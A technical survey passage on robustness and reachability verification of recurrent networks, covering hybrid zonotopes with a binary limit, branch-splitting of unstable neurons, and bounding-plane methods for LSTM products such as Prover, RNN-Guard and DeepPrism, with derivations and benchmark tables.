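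The tool's version for image networks, which have no recurrent loop, provides the clearest measurements of how much memory sparse storage saves. On VGG16, a very large image classifier, sparse sets needed up to 38.91 MB when 20 pixels of an image could change, while ordinary sets needed up to 0.59 GB. When 200 pixels could change, the computation with ordinary sets ran out of memory on a computer with about 126 GB, but the one with sparse sets finished in 642.5 seconds.

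On smaller networks, the extra bookkeeping can make sparse sets slower than ordinary ones. In one test on a digit classifier, 99% of the cases were proved with either kind, but the computation took 0.534 seconds with sparse sets and 0.190 with ordinary ones. For an RNN, sparse storage is therefore most useful when a long horizon or a large input makes the star too big for memory. It does not reduce the number of unstable neurons or the number of LPs solved for them.

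## Treating selected neurons exactly to shrink the set

A verifier can treat a few unstable neurons exactly and relax the rest. Zhang and Xu do this while building the set, within a limit the user sets in advance. Lin and Hong relax every neuron first and treat some exactly only if the proof fails.

### Hybrid zonotopes

*Hybrid zonotopes* (2021) introduced a way of writing non-convex sets that resembles a star set but has some weights with only two possible values. A hybrid zonotope contains every point of the form

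$$x = c + G_c\,\xi + G_b\,\beta \quad \text{where} \quad A_c\,\xi + A_b\,\beta = d$$

Each continuous variable $\xi_i$ lies between −1 and 1, and each binary variable $\beta_j$ is either −1 or 1. Fixing all the binary variables leaves a convex polytope, or the empty set if the constraints rule out that combination. A hybrid zonotope with $n_b$ binary variables is therefore a union of up to $2^{n_b}$ polytopes.

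One binary variable is enough to represent an unstable ReLU exactly. Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks*, show how to do this for a pre-activation range that is symmetric about zero. An equivalent encoding for any range from $l$ to $u$, with pre-activation $a$ and output $y$, is

$$y = \frac{u}{2}(1 + \xi_1), \qquad a = y + \frac{l}{2}(1 - \xi_2)$$

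$$\xi_1 = \xi_3 + \beta - 1, \qquad \xi_2 = \xi_4 + \beta + 1$$

If $\beta = -1$, the third equation becomes $\xi_1 = \xi_3 - 2$, which is possible only if $\xi_1 = -1$. The output is then 0, and $a$ runs from $l$ to 0 as $\xi_2$ varies. If $\beta = 1$, the fourth equation forces $\xi_2 = 1$, so $y = a$, and both run from 0 to $u$. The two cases give the two pieces of the ReLU graph. One more constraint sets $a$ equal to the neuron's actual pre-activation, which depends on earlier variables.

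Zhang and Xu relax a neuron by making its binary variable $\beta$ continuous, so that it may take any value between −1 and 1. The same equations then describe the triangle, because they require only that $\xi_1 \le \beta \le \xi_2$, and $\xi_1 \le \xi_2$ is the inequality for the chord.

Let $N_t$ be the number of unstable neurons in all the computations up to step $t$. The exact reachable set then needs the following, in addition to the variables and constraints of the input set:

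$$4N_t \text{ continuous variables}, \quad N_t \text{ binary variables}, \quad 3N_t \text{ constraints}$$

In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) used six continuous variables and five constraints per neuron, so their encoding also grows linearly with the number of neurons. An earlier encoding of theirs grew exponentially.

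In the example network, both neurons are unstable at every step, so $N_{20} = 40$. Representing the exact set at step 20 takes 160 continuous variables, 40 binary variables and 120 constraints, plus one variable for each of the 20 inputs. The exact star algorithm needs about 2.3 billion stars for the same set.

### Where the exponential cost went

A hybrid zonotope is quick to build, but checking whether it touches an unsafe region can be slow. The verifier intersects the two sets and tests whether the result is empty by minimising the largest $|\xi_i|$ subject to the constraints, with every $\beta_j$ equal to −1 or 1. If the minimum is above 1, the intersection is empty and the property holds.

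This is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), and a safety proof over $T$ steps requires $T - 1$ of them. Forty binary variables have about a trillion combinations, although a good solver can rule out many at once. The exact star algorithm takes exponential time to build the set and then needs only a linear program (LP) for each star. With a hybrid zonotope, that work is delayed until the set is queried, and each new query may require it again. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024), which describes a verification tool with several set representations, limits hybrid zonotopes to small networks for now because the MILPs are so hard to solve.

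Finding each neuron's exact range would also take two MILPs. Zhang and Xu use quick bounds from CROWN instead. These bounds do not enlarge the exact set, because the encoding is correct for any range that contains the true one. However, a loose range can add an unnecessary binary variable for a stable neuron.

### The binary limit

To control the cost of searching, the user chooses a binary limit, $N_b$. Zhang and Xu compute a range for every neuron at every step, then rank all the unstable ones by the area of their triangles, $-lu/2$. The top $N_b$ keep their binary variables and the others become triangles. If $N_b$ is at most $N_t$, the neurons contribute

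$$5N_t - N_b \text{ continuous variables}, \quad N_b \text{ binary variables}, \quad 3N_t \text{ constraints}$$

A lower limit reduces the worst-case time for a query, which needs at most $2^{N_b}$ LPs. With a fixed limit, that time grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the length of the horizon. A lower limit saves no memory, because the total number of variables is $5N_t$ whatever the limit.

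At step 1 of the example network, a limit of 0 gives the usual triangle and a limit of 2 gives the exact L-shape. With a limit of 1, if the first neuron is the one treated exactly, the result is the vertical arm of the L-shape together with a smaller triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). This set has half the area of the original triangle and is enough to prove that the two units are never both at least 0.4, which no convex enclosure can do.

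The limit also slows the growth of error over time. The next table gives the bound on the sum of the two units after step 4 when LPs are used to find the neurons' ranges. The true maximum of this sum is 1.875.

| Binary limit | Neurons treated exactly | Bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 3.11 |
| 2 | both at step 4 | 2.49 |
| 4 | both at steps 3 and 4 | 1.95 |
| 6 | both at steps 2, 3 and 4 | 1.875 |
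| 8 | all | 1.875 |

With a limit of 2, the verifier can prove that the sum never exceeds 2.5 at step 4, which it could not do with triangles alone.

Zhang and Xu prove that raising the limit never makes the set larger and that the set is exact once $N_b$ reaches $N_t$. Because they compute the ranges and the ranking before applying the limit, a higher limit keeps every neuron that was already exact and adds more. Each added neuron replaces a triangle with the ReLU graph inside it. The operations that build the set preserve inclusion, meaning that smaller inputs cannot produce a larger result, so the new set lies inside the old one. When $N_b \ge N_t$, no triangles remain and nothing is approximate. ∎

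The proof would not work if the verifier recomputed the ranking for each limit, because a higher limit might then drop a neuron that a lower limit had treated exactly. The theorem also allows the set to stay the same when the limit rises, as it does between limits of 6 and 8 in the table.

### Is triangle area a good guide?

Most earlier methods choose neurons layer by layer, as the star method does with its relaxation factor. Ranking all neurons together lets most of the binary variables go to a layer or time step with large triangles. It also fixes the number of binary variables in advance, unlike the rule in Zhang and Xu (2025), *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes*. That rule treats a neuron exactly if $|l|/u$ and $u/|l|$ both exceed a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, a neuron with a range of −0.001 to 0.001 gets a binary variable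 although its triangle is tiny, while one with a range of −1 to 20 gets none although its triangle has an area of 10.

Area is still only a rough guide, because it ignores how much the rest of the network depends on the neuron. If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are close to zero, treating it exactly gains almost nothing, however large the triangle. The 2025 paper does use outgoing weights, but to choose which neurons to replace with plain intervals. It scores each neuron by multiplying the width of its output range by the sum of the absolute values of its outgoing weights, and replaces those with low scores.

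Area also doesn't account for the time step at which an error occurs. Ranges tend to widen over the steps as error accumulates, so late neurons tend to rank higher, as they did in the table. In a network that magnifies differences from step to step, an early error can enlarge the final set more than a later one with a larger triangle. Zhang and Xu note that their method could use other scores, and the proof of shrinkage holds for any ranking that stays fixed.

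### Keeping the link in a closed loop

In a closed loop, the new input and the old hidden state both depend on the initial state. The constrained product preserves this link. Suppose that set $Z$ holds the old hidden states and set $Y$ holds the new inputs to the layer. The verifier built $Y$ later in the same computation, so its description contains all of $Z$'s variables and constraints and some more. The constrained product places the two vectors side by side but keeps a single copy of the shared variables:

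$$\left\{ \begin{pmatrix} c_Z + G_Z\,\xi_Z \\ c_Y + G_Y\,\xi_Y \end{pmatrix} \;:\; \xi_Y \text{ satisfies the constraints of } Y \right\}$$

Here $\xi_Z$ is the first part of $\xi_Y$, and both may include binary variables. An ordinary product would give $Z$ its own copy of the variables, whose values could then differ from those in $Y$. In the earlier feedback example, the constrained product gives the correct pre-activation of exactly 0.

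Zhang and Xu use the same operation to pair each initial state with the state it leads to at step $t$. These pairs give the forward reachable set when the initial states are restricted to a starting set, and the backward reachable set when the later states are restricted to a target.

### The two-cart example

Zhang and Xu tested the method on the two carts with springs and dampers. One RNN with four hidden units models the carts and another with eight imitates their controller. Together they compute 48 hidden values in the four updates that lead to step 5, and few of these neurons are unstable:

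| Step | Unstable neurons so far | Combinations, exact set | Combinations, limit of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 32 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 4 |
| 5 | 9 | 512 | 4 |

Zhang and Xu used a limit of 9 for the exact sets and a limit of 2 for the approximate ones. In another example, where an RNN with ten hidden units imitates a simple controlled system, the set at step 5 shrinks as the limit increases over five values.

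The method behaves as the theorem predicts in these examples, but they are too small to test whether it scales. A computer can easily check 512 combinations one by one, whereas the speaker-recognition network with eight recurrent units could have 160 unstable neurons by step 20. That network's inputs can also change at every step, while the carts have only four uncertain numbers, all in the initial state. Zhang and Xu give no computing times and do not compare their ranking with a random choice of neurons. Any safety proof would apply only to the RNN that models the carts, and real carts may behave differently.

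The 2025 paper reports larger tests, but only on feedforward networks. Hybrid zonotopes proved the larger network robust on 68.8% of 1,000 handwritten-digit images at the strongest perturbation tested, taking 3.6 seconds per image on average. α-CROWN, which uses optimised linear bounds, proved it robust on 66.7% and averaged 0.66 seconds. Treating some neurons exactly therefore gave a modest improvement but took about five times as long.

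### Splitting after a failed proof

Lin and Hong start with linear bounds from POPQORN. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the input is certified and no neuron needs splitting. Otherwise, their method continues as follows:

1. It gives every hidden value at every time step an attribution score, which estimates how much that value contributes to the score of the predicted class. The estimate is a gradient-based version of SHAP, a standard technique for explaining predictions.
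2. It discards the stable neurons, keeps the five unstable ones with the highest scores, and sorts these by time step.
3. It splits the range of the earliest one at zero. One branch uses the range from 0 to $u$ and the other the range from $l$ to 0, so the ReLU is linear in each.
4. It recomputes the ranges at all later steps and then the output bounds, separately for each branch. If both branches pass, the input is certified. If not, the method moves on to the next neuron.

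Splitting early neurons first makes sense because a tighter range at step 1 can tighten every later range. Lin and Hong illustrate this with made-up bounds for a two-step network. Before any split, the predicted class scores at least 0.18 but another class could score as high as 0.21, so the proof fails. Splitting a neuron at step 1 changes these bounds to 0.23 and 0.19 in one branch, and to 0.27 and 0.17 in the other. The proof now succeeds in both branches, so the unstable neuron at step 2 can stay relaxed.

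Lin and Hong allow at most 31 refinements, enough to build a full binary tree over five neurons, with 32 branches. If any branch still fails, the result is UNKNOWN.

The published formulas lose some of the benefit of a split and can even loosen a bound. They compute the final bounds over the whole input ball in both branches, although only part of the ball leads to each. Suppose the score is the output $y$ of a single neuron whose input $a$ ranges from −1 to 1. Before the split, the lower line $y \ge a/2$ gives a lower bound of −0.5. In the positive branch $y = a$, and the minimum over the whole ball is −1, although the true minimum in that branch is 0. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, avoid this by keeping each split as an extra constraint on the inputs.

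### How many proofs did splitting recover?

Lin and Hong cut CIFAR-10 images into sequences of 8 to 32 steps and trained RNNs with 16 to 128 hidden units to classify them. For each of the first 50 test images, they raised ε from 0.005 in steps of 0.001 until the linear bounds failed or ε reached 0.1. They then tried splitting on the failed inputs, using the ε at which the bounds had failed. The table shows how many of those inputs were recovered by splitting.

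| Length | ReLU, 16 units | ReLU, 32 units | ReLU, 128 units | tanh, 16 units | tanh, 64 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 of 43 | 33 of 47 | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| 12 | 16 of 47 | 20 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| 24 | 16 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 11 of 50 |
| 32 | 18 of 50 | 17 of 50 | 4 of 50 | 16 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

Splitting works best on short sequences and fairly small networks. A 32-unit network computes 256 hidden values over 8 steps, so five neurons are about 2% of the total. A 128-unit network computes 4,096 over 32 steps, so five neurons are about 0.1%. The results were similar on pen strokes of handwritten digits, which have 30 to 45 steps. Across the four ReLU networks for each length, splitting recovered 58 of 200 inputs at 30 steps and 25 of 200 at 45.

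The test favours splitting in two ways. First, unless the linear bounds failed at the very first ε, they had succeeded at a value only 0.001 smaller, so they usually missed by little and a small improvement could be enough. A recovered input shows that the certified ε rose by at least one step of 0.001, but possibly by no more. Second, POPQORN is a fairly loose starting point. It bounds an unstable ReLU with a parallelogram instead of the triangle, so a tighter relaxation might have recovered some of the same inputs without any splits. However, some of the unrecovered inputs may really be vulnerable, and no method could certify those.

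Splitting always increased the average running time, more for tanh than for ReLU. A split ReLU becomes exact, while a split tanh needs new bounding lines in each branch. The attribution scores take longer to compute for longer sequences, but the method computes them only once per input. Most of the extra time goes into checking the branches. Lin and Hong average the time over all values of ε, including those where the linear bounds succeeded at once, so a single hard input can take much longer than the average.

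### Where to split a smooth function

Splitting tanh or sigmoid at zero does not make either half linear, and zero may be a poor place to split. If a neuron's range is −0.1 to 3, a split at zero cuts off a sliver and leaves most of the curve as loosely bounded as before. For their LSTMs, Lin and Hong therefore choose the split point $p$ that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides:

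$$P(p) = \int_l^p \big(\overline{h}_1(v) - \underline{h}_1(v)\big)\,dv + \int_p^u \big(\overline{h}_2(v) - \underline{h}_2(v)\big)\,dv$$

Shi and colleagues had already used this criterion. They compute the best points for many possible ranges in advance and store them in a table. Building the table took 761 seconds for an LSTM, but it only has to be done once per network.

Lin and Hong argue that the rule never loosens the abstraction, because $p = l$ and $p = u$ leave the range unsplit, so the minimum area over $p$ cannot exceed the area without a split. This shows only that the area does not grow. Lines with a smaller area between them can still give looser output bounds, as in the sigmoid example.

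Their method also considers only neurons whose range contains zero. For ReLU, these are the only neurons with any error. A tanh neuron with a range from 1 to 3 also has error, but the method never considers it.

On small LSTMs that classify handwritten digits, splitting recovered these shares of the failed inputs:

| Time steps | 4 units | 8 units | 16 units | 32 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 of 44 | 22 of 40 | 23 of 27 | 14 of 16 |
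| 2 | 19 of 50 | 38 of 49 | 32 of 43 | 23 of 34 |
| 4 | 24 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| 7 | 11 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 8 of 50 |

Lin and Hong point out that the most inputs are recovered at two steps. That is partly because fewer inputs fail at one step. With 16 or 32 units, the share recovered falls steadily, from more than 80% at one step to 16% at seven. Each LSTM step contains several gates, so the number of approximated functions grows quickly while the number of splits stays fixed.

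The gains were smaller when Shi and colleagues started from tighter bounds and tested at a fixed ε. With up to 300 seconds per input, splitting raised the number of inputs proved robust from 82 to 84 on a seven-step LSTM for handwritten digits, where at most 98 inputs could be robust because attacks succeeded on the rest. On two four-step LSTMs for CIFAR-10, it raised the number from 16 to 20 on one and from 9 to 14 on the other, out of 100 inputs that simpler bounds had failed to certify.

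### Looseness and influence

A neuron is worth treating exactly only if its relaxation is loose and it has a strong influence on the result. Triangle area measures only the looseness. Attribution measures only the influence, so it can select an important neuron whose relaxation is already almost exact.

Shi and colleagues combine the two by estimating what the final bound would be after each possible split. The estimate is quick because it reuses linear bounds saved from the first proof attempt. They tested this on feedforward networks. On a network with sine activations, choosing neurons with an older score and splitting their ranges in the middle certified 9 of 100 inputs. The new score raised this to 56, and better split points raised it to 60. For a sigmoid network, the numbers were 34, 57 and 58. A similar score might well help RNNs too, because a fixed budget covers a smaller share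 of their neurons as the sequence gets longer.

### A set or a verdict

Five binary variables allow up to 32 cases, as do five split neurons, but the two methods use them differently. Zhang and Xu fix the number of binary variables before they know what the user will ask. They compute a set that the user can check against any number of unsafe regions, or trace backwards to find the initial states that lead to a failure. Lin and Hong split neurons only when the linear bounds can't certify an input. They choose neurons that matter to one particular prediction, so the result applies only to that prediction.

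Splitting a neuron can also tighten the bounds on other neurons, because the later ranges are recomputed in every branch, which may make other neurons stable. The hybrid zonotope keeps its initial ranges, but its triangles are tighter than POPQORN's lines, and its shared variables preserve the links between neurons. The two papers share no test network, so their results do not show which method proves more in a given time.

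A reusable set is likely to be worth the effort for a control system with many safety questions, while splitting on demand usually suits a classifier with thousands of inputs and one question about each. A user can also refine a hybrid zonotope on demand by starting with a binary limit of 0 and raising it only when a query fails. Each new set lies inside the last, so any safety property proved with an earlier set also holds for the new one.

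## LSTMs and other gated networks

The exact reachable set of an LSTM is not a union of polytopes, so researchers judge tightness mainly by comparing verifiers with each other. In one comparison, the newest of three verifiers certified 83 of 100 images, while the older two certified 45 and 40. The newest verifier's lead is much smaller on wider networks and on speech.

### How an LSTM computes

Besides the hidden state $h_t$, an LSTM carries a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, from step to step. It computes three gates and a candidate for the new cell state:

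$$f_t = \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + U_f x_t + b_f), \qquad i_t = \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + U_i x_t + b_i)$$

$$o_t = \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + U_o x_t + b_o), \qquad \tilde c_t = \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + U_c x_t + b_c)$$

It then updates the two states:

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors. The sigmoid σ returns values between 0 and 1, so each gate scales the entries it multiplies. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state remains, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the candidate is added, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state.

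Each unit computes three products per step. A network with 32 units therefore computes 384 products over four steps, and a verifier has to enclose every one.

### No exact set to compare with

A ReLU network is linear on each piece of its input set, so its exact reachable set is a union of polytopes. An LSTM has no such pieces because sigmoid and tanh are not linear on any interval. An LSTM also multiplies gates by other values, and these products can produce curved reachable sets even if the activations are piecewise linear. For example, if a gate and the value it multiplies both equal $x$, the reachable pairs $(x, x^2)$ lie on a parabola, which no finite union of polytopes can match exactly.

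Attacks still limit how loose a verifier can be. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, computed certified perturbation bounds for LSTMs with 32 hidden units that classify handwritten digits, and also attacked the same networks. The table gives averages over the test images, with every step perturbed:

| Time steps | Largest certified ε | ε of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0202 | 0.2546 |
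| 7 | 0.0165 | 0.2635 |
| 14 | 0.0099 | 0.3148 |

The true limit lies between the two columns, which differ by a factor of about 13 at four steps and 32 at fourteen. Some of that gap comes from the attack, which prioritizes finding any wrong answer over finding the smallest change that causes one. But the certified bound halves as the sequence gets longer, while the changes found by the attack do not get smaller, so the verifier's error is probably growing. The range is too wide for attacks to rank two verifiers that differ by 20%, but running both verifiers on the same network can rank them.

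### Two planes around a product

Take the product $\sigma(x)\tanh(y)$, where $x$ is a gate's pre-activation and $y$ is the number that goes into tanh. Suppose the verifier knows that $x$ lies between $l_x$ and $u_x$ and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$. Over this rectangle the product forms a curved surface, and the verifier looks for one plane below it and one above:

$$A_l x + B_l y + C_l \;\le\; \sigma(x)\tanh(y) \;\le\; A_u x + B_u y + C_u$$

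The verifier substitutes these planes back to the inputs, as it does with the two lines that bound a single activation function. The products $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$ have the form $\sigma(x)\,y$ and need separate planes.

The simplest planes are horizontal, at the lowest and highest values of the product. They are easy to find because the product always increases with $y$, so its extremes lie at corners of the rectangle. But they don't capture how the product depends on $x$ and $y$.

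The table compares three pairs of planes on the square where $x$ and $y$ both run from −1 to 1. The product's true maximum there is 0.557.

| Planes | Gap at the centre | Highest point of the upper plane |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1.11 | 0.557 |
| Closest parallel pair | 0.36 | 0.563 |
| Smallest volume between them | 0.35 | 0.557 |

The gap at the centre is also the average gap, because a plane's average height over a rectangle is its height at the centre. Tilting the planes therefore removes about two thirds of the enclosed volume. No simple formula gives the best tilted planes for an arbitrary rectangle, and the verifiers differ mainly in how they search for them.

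### POPQORN and Cert-RNN

POPQORN was the first verifier to give guaranteed bounds for LSTMs. It finds each bounding plane by gradient descent, constraining the plane to stay above or below the surface it bounds. This takes a long time when a network has hundreds of products. On a server with 16 graphics processors, Ko and colleagues needed about four hours for 1,000 inputs with four time steps, and a day when the inputs had 14 time steps.

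*Cert-RNN* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2021) replaced the search with formulas that give the planes for each of nine cases, depending on where the rectangle lies. Its verifier stores sets as zonotopes, so the two planes around a product must be parallel. An earlier version enclosed the sigmoid, the tanh and their product one after another, which added three error terms per product. Enclosing the whole expression at once adds only one.

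They compared the two verifiers on LSTMs with 32 units per layer, again on handwritten digits. Here they let only one step of the sequence change at a time and took the smallest bound over all steps as the bound for that input.

| Layers | POPQORN: certified ε, time | Cert-RNN: certified ε, time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0152, 46.8 min | 0.0187, 2.7 min |
| 2 | 0.0147, 150.0 min | 0.0176, 8.4 min |
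| 4 | 0.0093, 551.7 min | 0.0095, 29.2 min |
| 7 | 0.0054, 1,522.8 min | 0.0056, 91.0 min |

Cert-RNN was 17 to 19 times as fast at every depth. Its bounds were 23% larger with one layer but only about 4% larger with seven, so for deep LSTMs the formulas mostly improved speed.

### Prover: planes from sampled points

At about the same time, Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, developed Prover, which lets the two planes tilt differently. The best lower plane is the one that leaves the least volume between itself and the surface. Finding it exactly would mean checking the constraint at infinitely many points, so Prover picks 100 random points $(x_k, y_k)$ in the rectangle and solves a small linear program:

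$$\min_{A,B,C} \sum_k \big(\sigma(x_k)\tanh(y_k) - A x_k - B y_k - C\big)$$

with the plane on or below the surface at each sampled point. There are only three unknowns, so this is quick. As the number of samples grows, the result approaches the best plane.

A plane that stays below the surface at 100 points may still cut through it elsewhere, and a proof that used such a plane could be wrong. Prover therefore computes the smallest value of

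$$F(x, y) = \sigma(x)\tanh(y) - Ax - By - C$$

over the whole rectangle and adds it to $C$. If the plane pokes through the surface, this value is negative and the plane moves down by exactly the largest violation. The minimum must lie at a corner, at a point on an edge where the slope along that edge is zero, or at an interior point where both partial derivatives are zero. Writing $s = \sigma(x)$ and $t = \tanh(y)$, the interior conditions are

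$$s(1-s)\,t = A, \qquad s(1 - t^2) = B$$

Eliminating $t$ leaves a quartic equation in $s$:

$$s^4 - (2 + B)s^3 + (1 + 2B)s^2 - Bs - A^2 = 0$$

It has at most four solutions, so Prover needs to evaluate $F$ at only a few points. The product $\sigma(x)\,y$ is easier because any flat point inside the rectangle is a saddle, so the minimum is always on the boundary.

In a comparison by Ryou and colleagues on ten images, each read in seven steps, Prover certified larger perturbations than POPQORN at every step. Perturbing the first step was the slowest case because the error passes through all the others. In that case, Prover took 65 seconds per image and POPQORN took 2,160.

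This speed made it practical to verify speech classifiers. Before classification, software converts the sound wave into frequencies, squares them and takes logarithms, so the verifier has to enclose those operations too. On spoken digits, Prover certified 86% of recordings at −90 dB, where the perturbation's peak is about 1/32,000 of the signal's. Using plain intervals for the squares and logarithms lowered this to 61%, and lowered the rate at −80 dB from 70% to 20%. Much of the looseness can therefore arise before the sequence reaches the LSTM.

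### RNN-Guard: adding a box

Parallel planes can overshoot the product's true range by an amount that is tiny in the table above but grows with the size of the rectangle. If $x$ and $y$ run from −2 to 2, the closest parallel pair reaches 0.95, although the product never exceeds 0.85. Rectangles get larger when an attacker can change every step, because the perturbations add up.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *RNN-Guard*, deal with this by storing two sets, a zonotope and a box, and using their intersection. The zonotope keeps the links between variables, and the box cuts each neuron back to a range that the zonotope alone may exceed. They tested it on networks that classify film reviews, with every word vector perturbed:

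| Network | Zonotope alone | Zonotope and box |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 32 units | 6.80% | 14.81% |
| LSTM, 64 units | 5.79% | 10.58% |
| GRU, 32 units | 17.38% | 17.83% |
| GRU, 64 units | 17.14% | 18.18% |

The percentages are the shares of test reviews that were certified. The box doubled or nearly doubled the LSTM percentages and changed the running time by no more than 0.1 seconds. Zhang et al. call their method the first certified defence against changes to all steps at once. The combination of zonotope and box was new, but Ko et al. and Ryou et al. had already certified LSTMs with every step perturbed.

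### DeepPrism: volume and surface area

The two planes and the four sides of the rectangle enclose a solid, which Lin and colleagues call a truncated rectangular prism. Their verifier, DeepPrism, chooses the planes by the shape of this solid. Its volume is the area of the base times the gap at the centre:

$$V = (u_x - l_x)(u_y - l_y)\,(z_c^u - z_c^l)$$

Here $z_c^u$ and $z_c^l$ are the heights of the upper and lower planes at the centre of the rectangle. This formula replaces Prover's sum over sampled points in the objective, but the constraints still use samples and the planes still need the same offset.

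Minimising the volume, as Lin and colleagues do, still chooses the two planes independently, because no constraint involves both planes and the volume is a sum of one term for each. Prover's objective is also the volume up to a constant, apart from sampling error, so with enough samples the two methods would leave the same volume. Lin and colleagues partly concede this, though they argue that Prover loses accuracy by choosing the planes separately and that minimising the volume links them.

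The real change is the second term. Many pairs of planes can have the same volume, because a plane can pivot about its centre. Lin and colleagues prefer the pair that gives the solid a smaller surface area. The exact area involves square roots, so they use the differences in height between each plane's corners, $z_1$ to $z_8$, and its centre:

$$\alpha\,(z_c^u - z_c^l) + (1 - \alpha)\left(\sum_{j=1}^{4} |z_j - z_c^u| + \sum_{j=5}^{8} |z_j - z_c^l|\right)$$

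To set α, they tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and kept 0.674, which gave the highest average certified margin. They interpreted this value as a slight preference for volume.

A short calculation suggests a different reading. Let $r$ be the upper plane's rise across the rectangle, in whichever of the two directions it is steeper. The four corner differences then add up to $2r$. The plane is nowhere more than $r$ above its centre, and it has to reach the product's maximum $M$ somewhere, so $z_c^u \ge M - r$. The upper plane's share of the objective is therefore at least

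$$\alpha(M - r) + 2(1 - \alpha)r = \alpha M + (2 - 3\alpha)r$$

If α is below 2/3, this is smallest at $r = 0$, so the best plane is flat and DeepPrism would use plain intervals. The tuned value is just above that threshold and makes the planes much flatter than minimising volume alone would. On the square from −1 to 1, the gap at the centre grows from 0.35 to 0.50, so the volume rises by about 40%.

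Planes that enclose a larger volume can still give tighter bounds for the whole network, as in the earlier sigmoid example. When the verifier substitutes backwards, it multiplies the looseness of every earlier step by the slopes of the later planes. Flatter planes add more error at their own step but carry over less from earlier steps, which probably explains why they help. Any α gives valid planes, so tuning it cannot produce a false proof.

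### How much DeepPrism gained

Lin and colleagues ran all three verifiers on LSTMs that classify handwritten digits, with an ε of 0.012 and one pair of planes per product. Each table cell gives the number of images certified out of 100 and the average time.

| Steps | Units | Layers | RNN-Guard | Prover | DeepPrism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 40, 5.84 s | 45, 1.47 s | 83, 1.79 s |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 25, 11.83 s | 49, 3.02 s | 68, 3.57 s |
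| 4 | 32 | 3 | 20, 17.71 s | 25, 4.56 s | 59, 5.25 s |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 53, 11.60 s | 81, 2.84 s | 88, 3.15 s |
| 4 | 128 | 1 | 62, 22.84 s | 86, 5.46 s | 93, 6.18 s |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 7, 10.89 s | 14, 2.70 s | 53, 3.03 s |

DeepPrism certified the most images on all six networks and took at most 22% longer than Prover. Its lead over Prover ranges from seven to 39 images and is smallest on the two wider networks, where Prover already certified more than 80.

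Prover did much better in its developers' own tests. Ryou and colleagues reported 89% for Prover with single planes at an ε of 0.01, on an LSTM the same size as the one in the first row. The first row's larger ε accounts for some of the difference between 89% and 45%, and the two LSTMs' separate training may account for the rest. On Ryou and colleagues' two-layer network, the figure dropped from 73% to 39% when ε rose from 0.01 to 0.013.

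On speech, DeepPrism outperformed Prover by at most three percentage points. For single spoken words at −100 dB, DeepPrism certified 46%, Prover 44% and RNN-Guard 20%; at −90 dB, DeepPrism and Prover both certified 14%. For spoken digits at −80 dB, DeepPrism certified 72%, Prover 70% and RNN-Guard 0%. DeepPrism was also slightly faster than Prover on both tasks. On film reviews, its lead over Prover peaked at 11 points at an ε of 0.07 and fell to one point at 0.09.

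### Combining several planes

The best plane for one product may not be the best for the network. Prover therefore has a second mode that prepares several planes for each product and chooses between them based on the final property. It cuts the rectangle into triangles along its diagonals and samples from each triangle and from the whole rectangle. This gives five candidate lower planes and five upper ones, and the offset makes each valid over the whole rectangle. A weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane if the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Prover adjusts the weights by gradient descent to raise the certified margin, and stops when the margin is positive or after 100 rounds.

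This offers more planes to choose from but, unlike splitting a neuron, creates no separate cases to prove, so one pair of planes still has to cover the whole curved surface. Splitting can give tighter bounds. Shi and colleagues point out that an entry of the cell state feeds both a tanh and the next step's product with the forget gate, so splitting its range once can tighten the bounds on both.

Ryou and colleagues illustrate the method on one LSTM step with two units and a single input between −1.2 and 1.2. They want to prove that the second unit's output always exceeds the first's. The true difference is never below about 0.10. With the best single planes, Prover proved only a lower bound of −0.11, but with mixed planes it proved a lower bound of 0.01, which establishes the property. On the two-layer digit network at an ε of 0.013, mixing raised the certified share from 39% to 89%.

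When both verifiers combine several planes, DeepPrism does only slightly better than Prover and takes longer. Lin and colleagues explain that the division and the gradient descent reduce the effect of the linear program. The surface-area term is a general heuristic for choosing planes that suit the network, and it helps most when the verifier must use one plane chosen in advance. Gradient descent directly measures which planes suit the network for each input, and it can correct a poor starting plane by changing its weight.

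Finer divisions give more candidates but take longer. The next table shows DeepPrism's results with 4, 9 and 16 rectangles at an ε of 0.017, for networks with 32 units per layer and four steps.

| Layers | 4 rectangles | 9 rectangles | 16 rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38%, 11.62 s | 38%, 23.38 s | 38%, 24.98 s |
| 2 | 65%, 21.42 s | 71%, 33.15 s | 76%, 37.64 s |
| 3 | 33%, 33.15 s | 35%, 65.34 s | 46%, 71.83 s |

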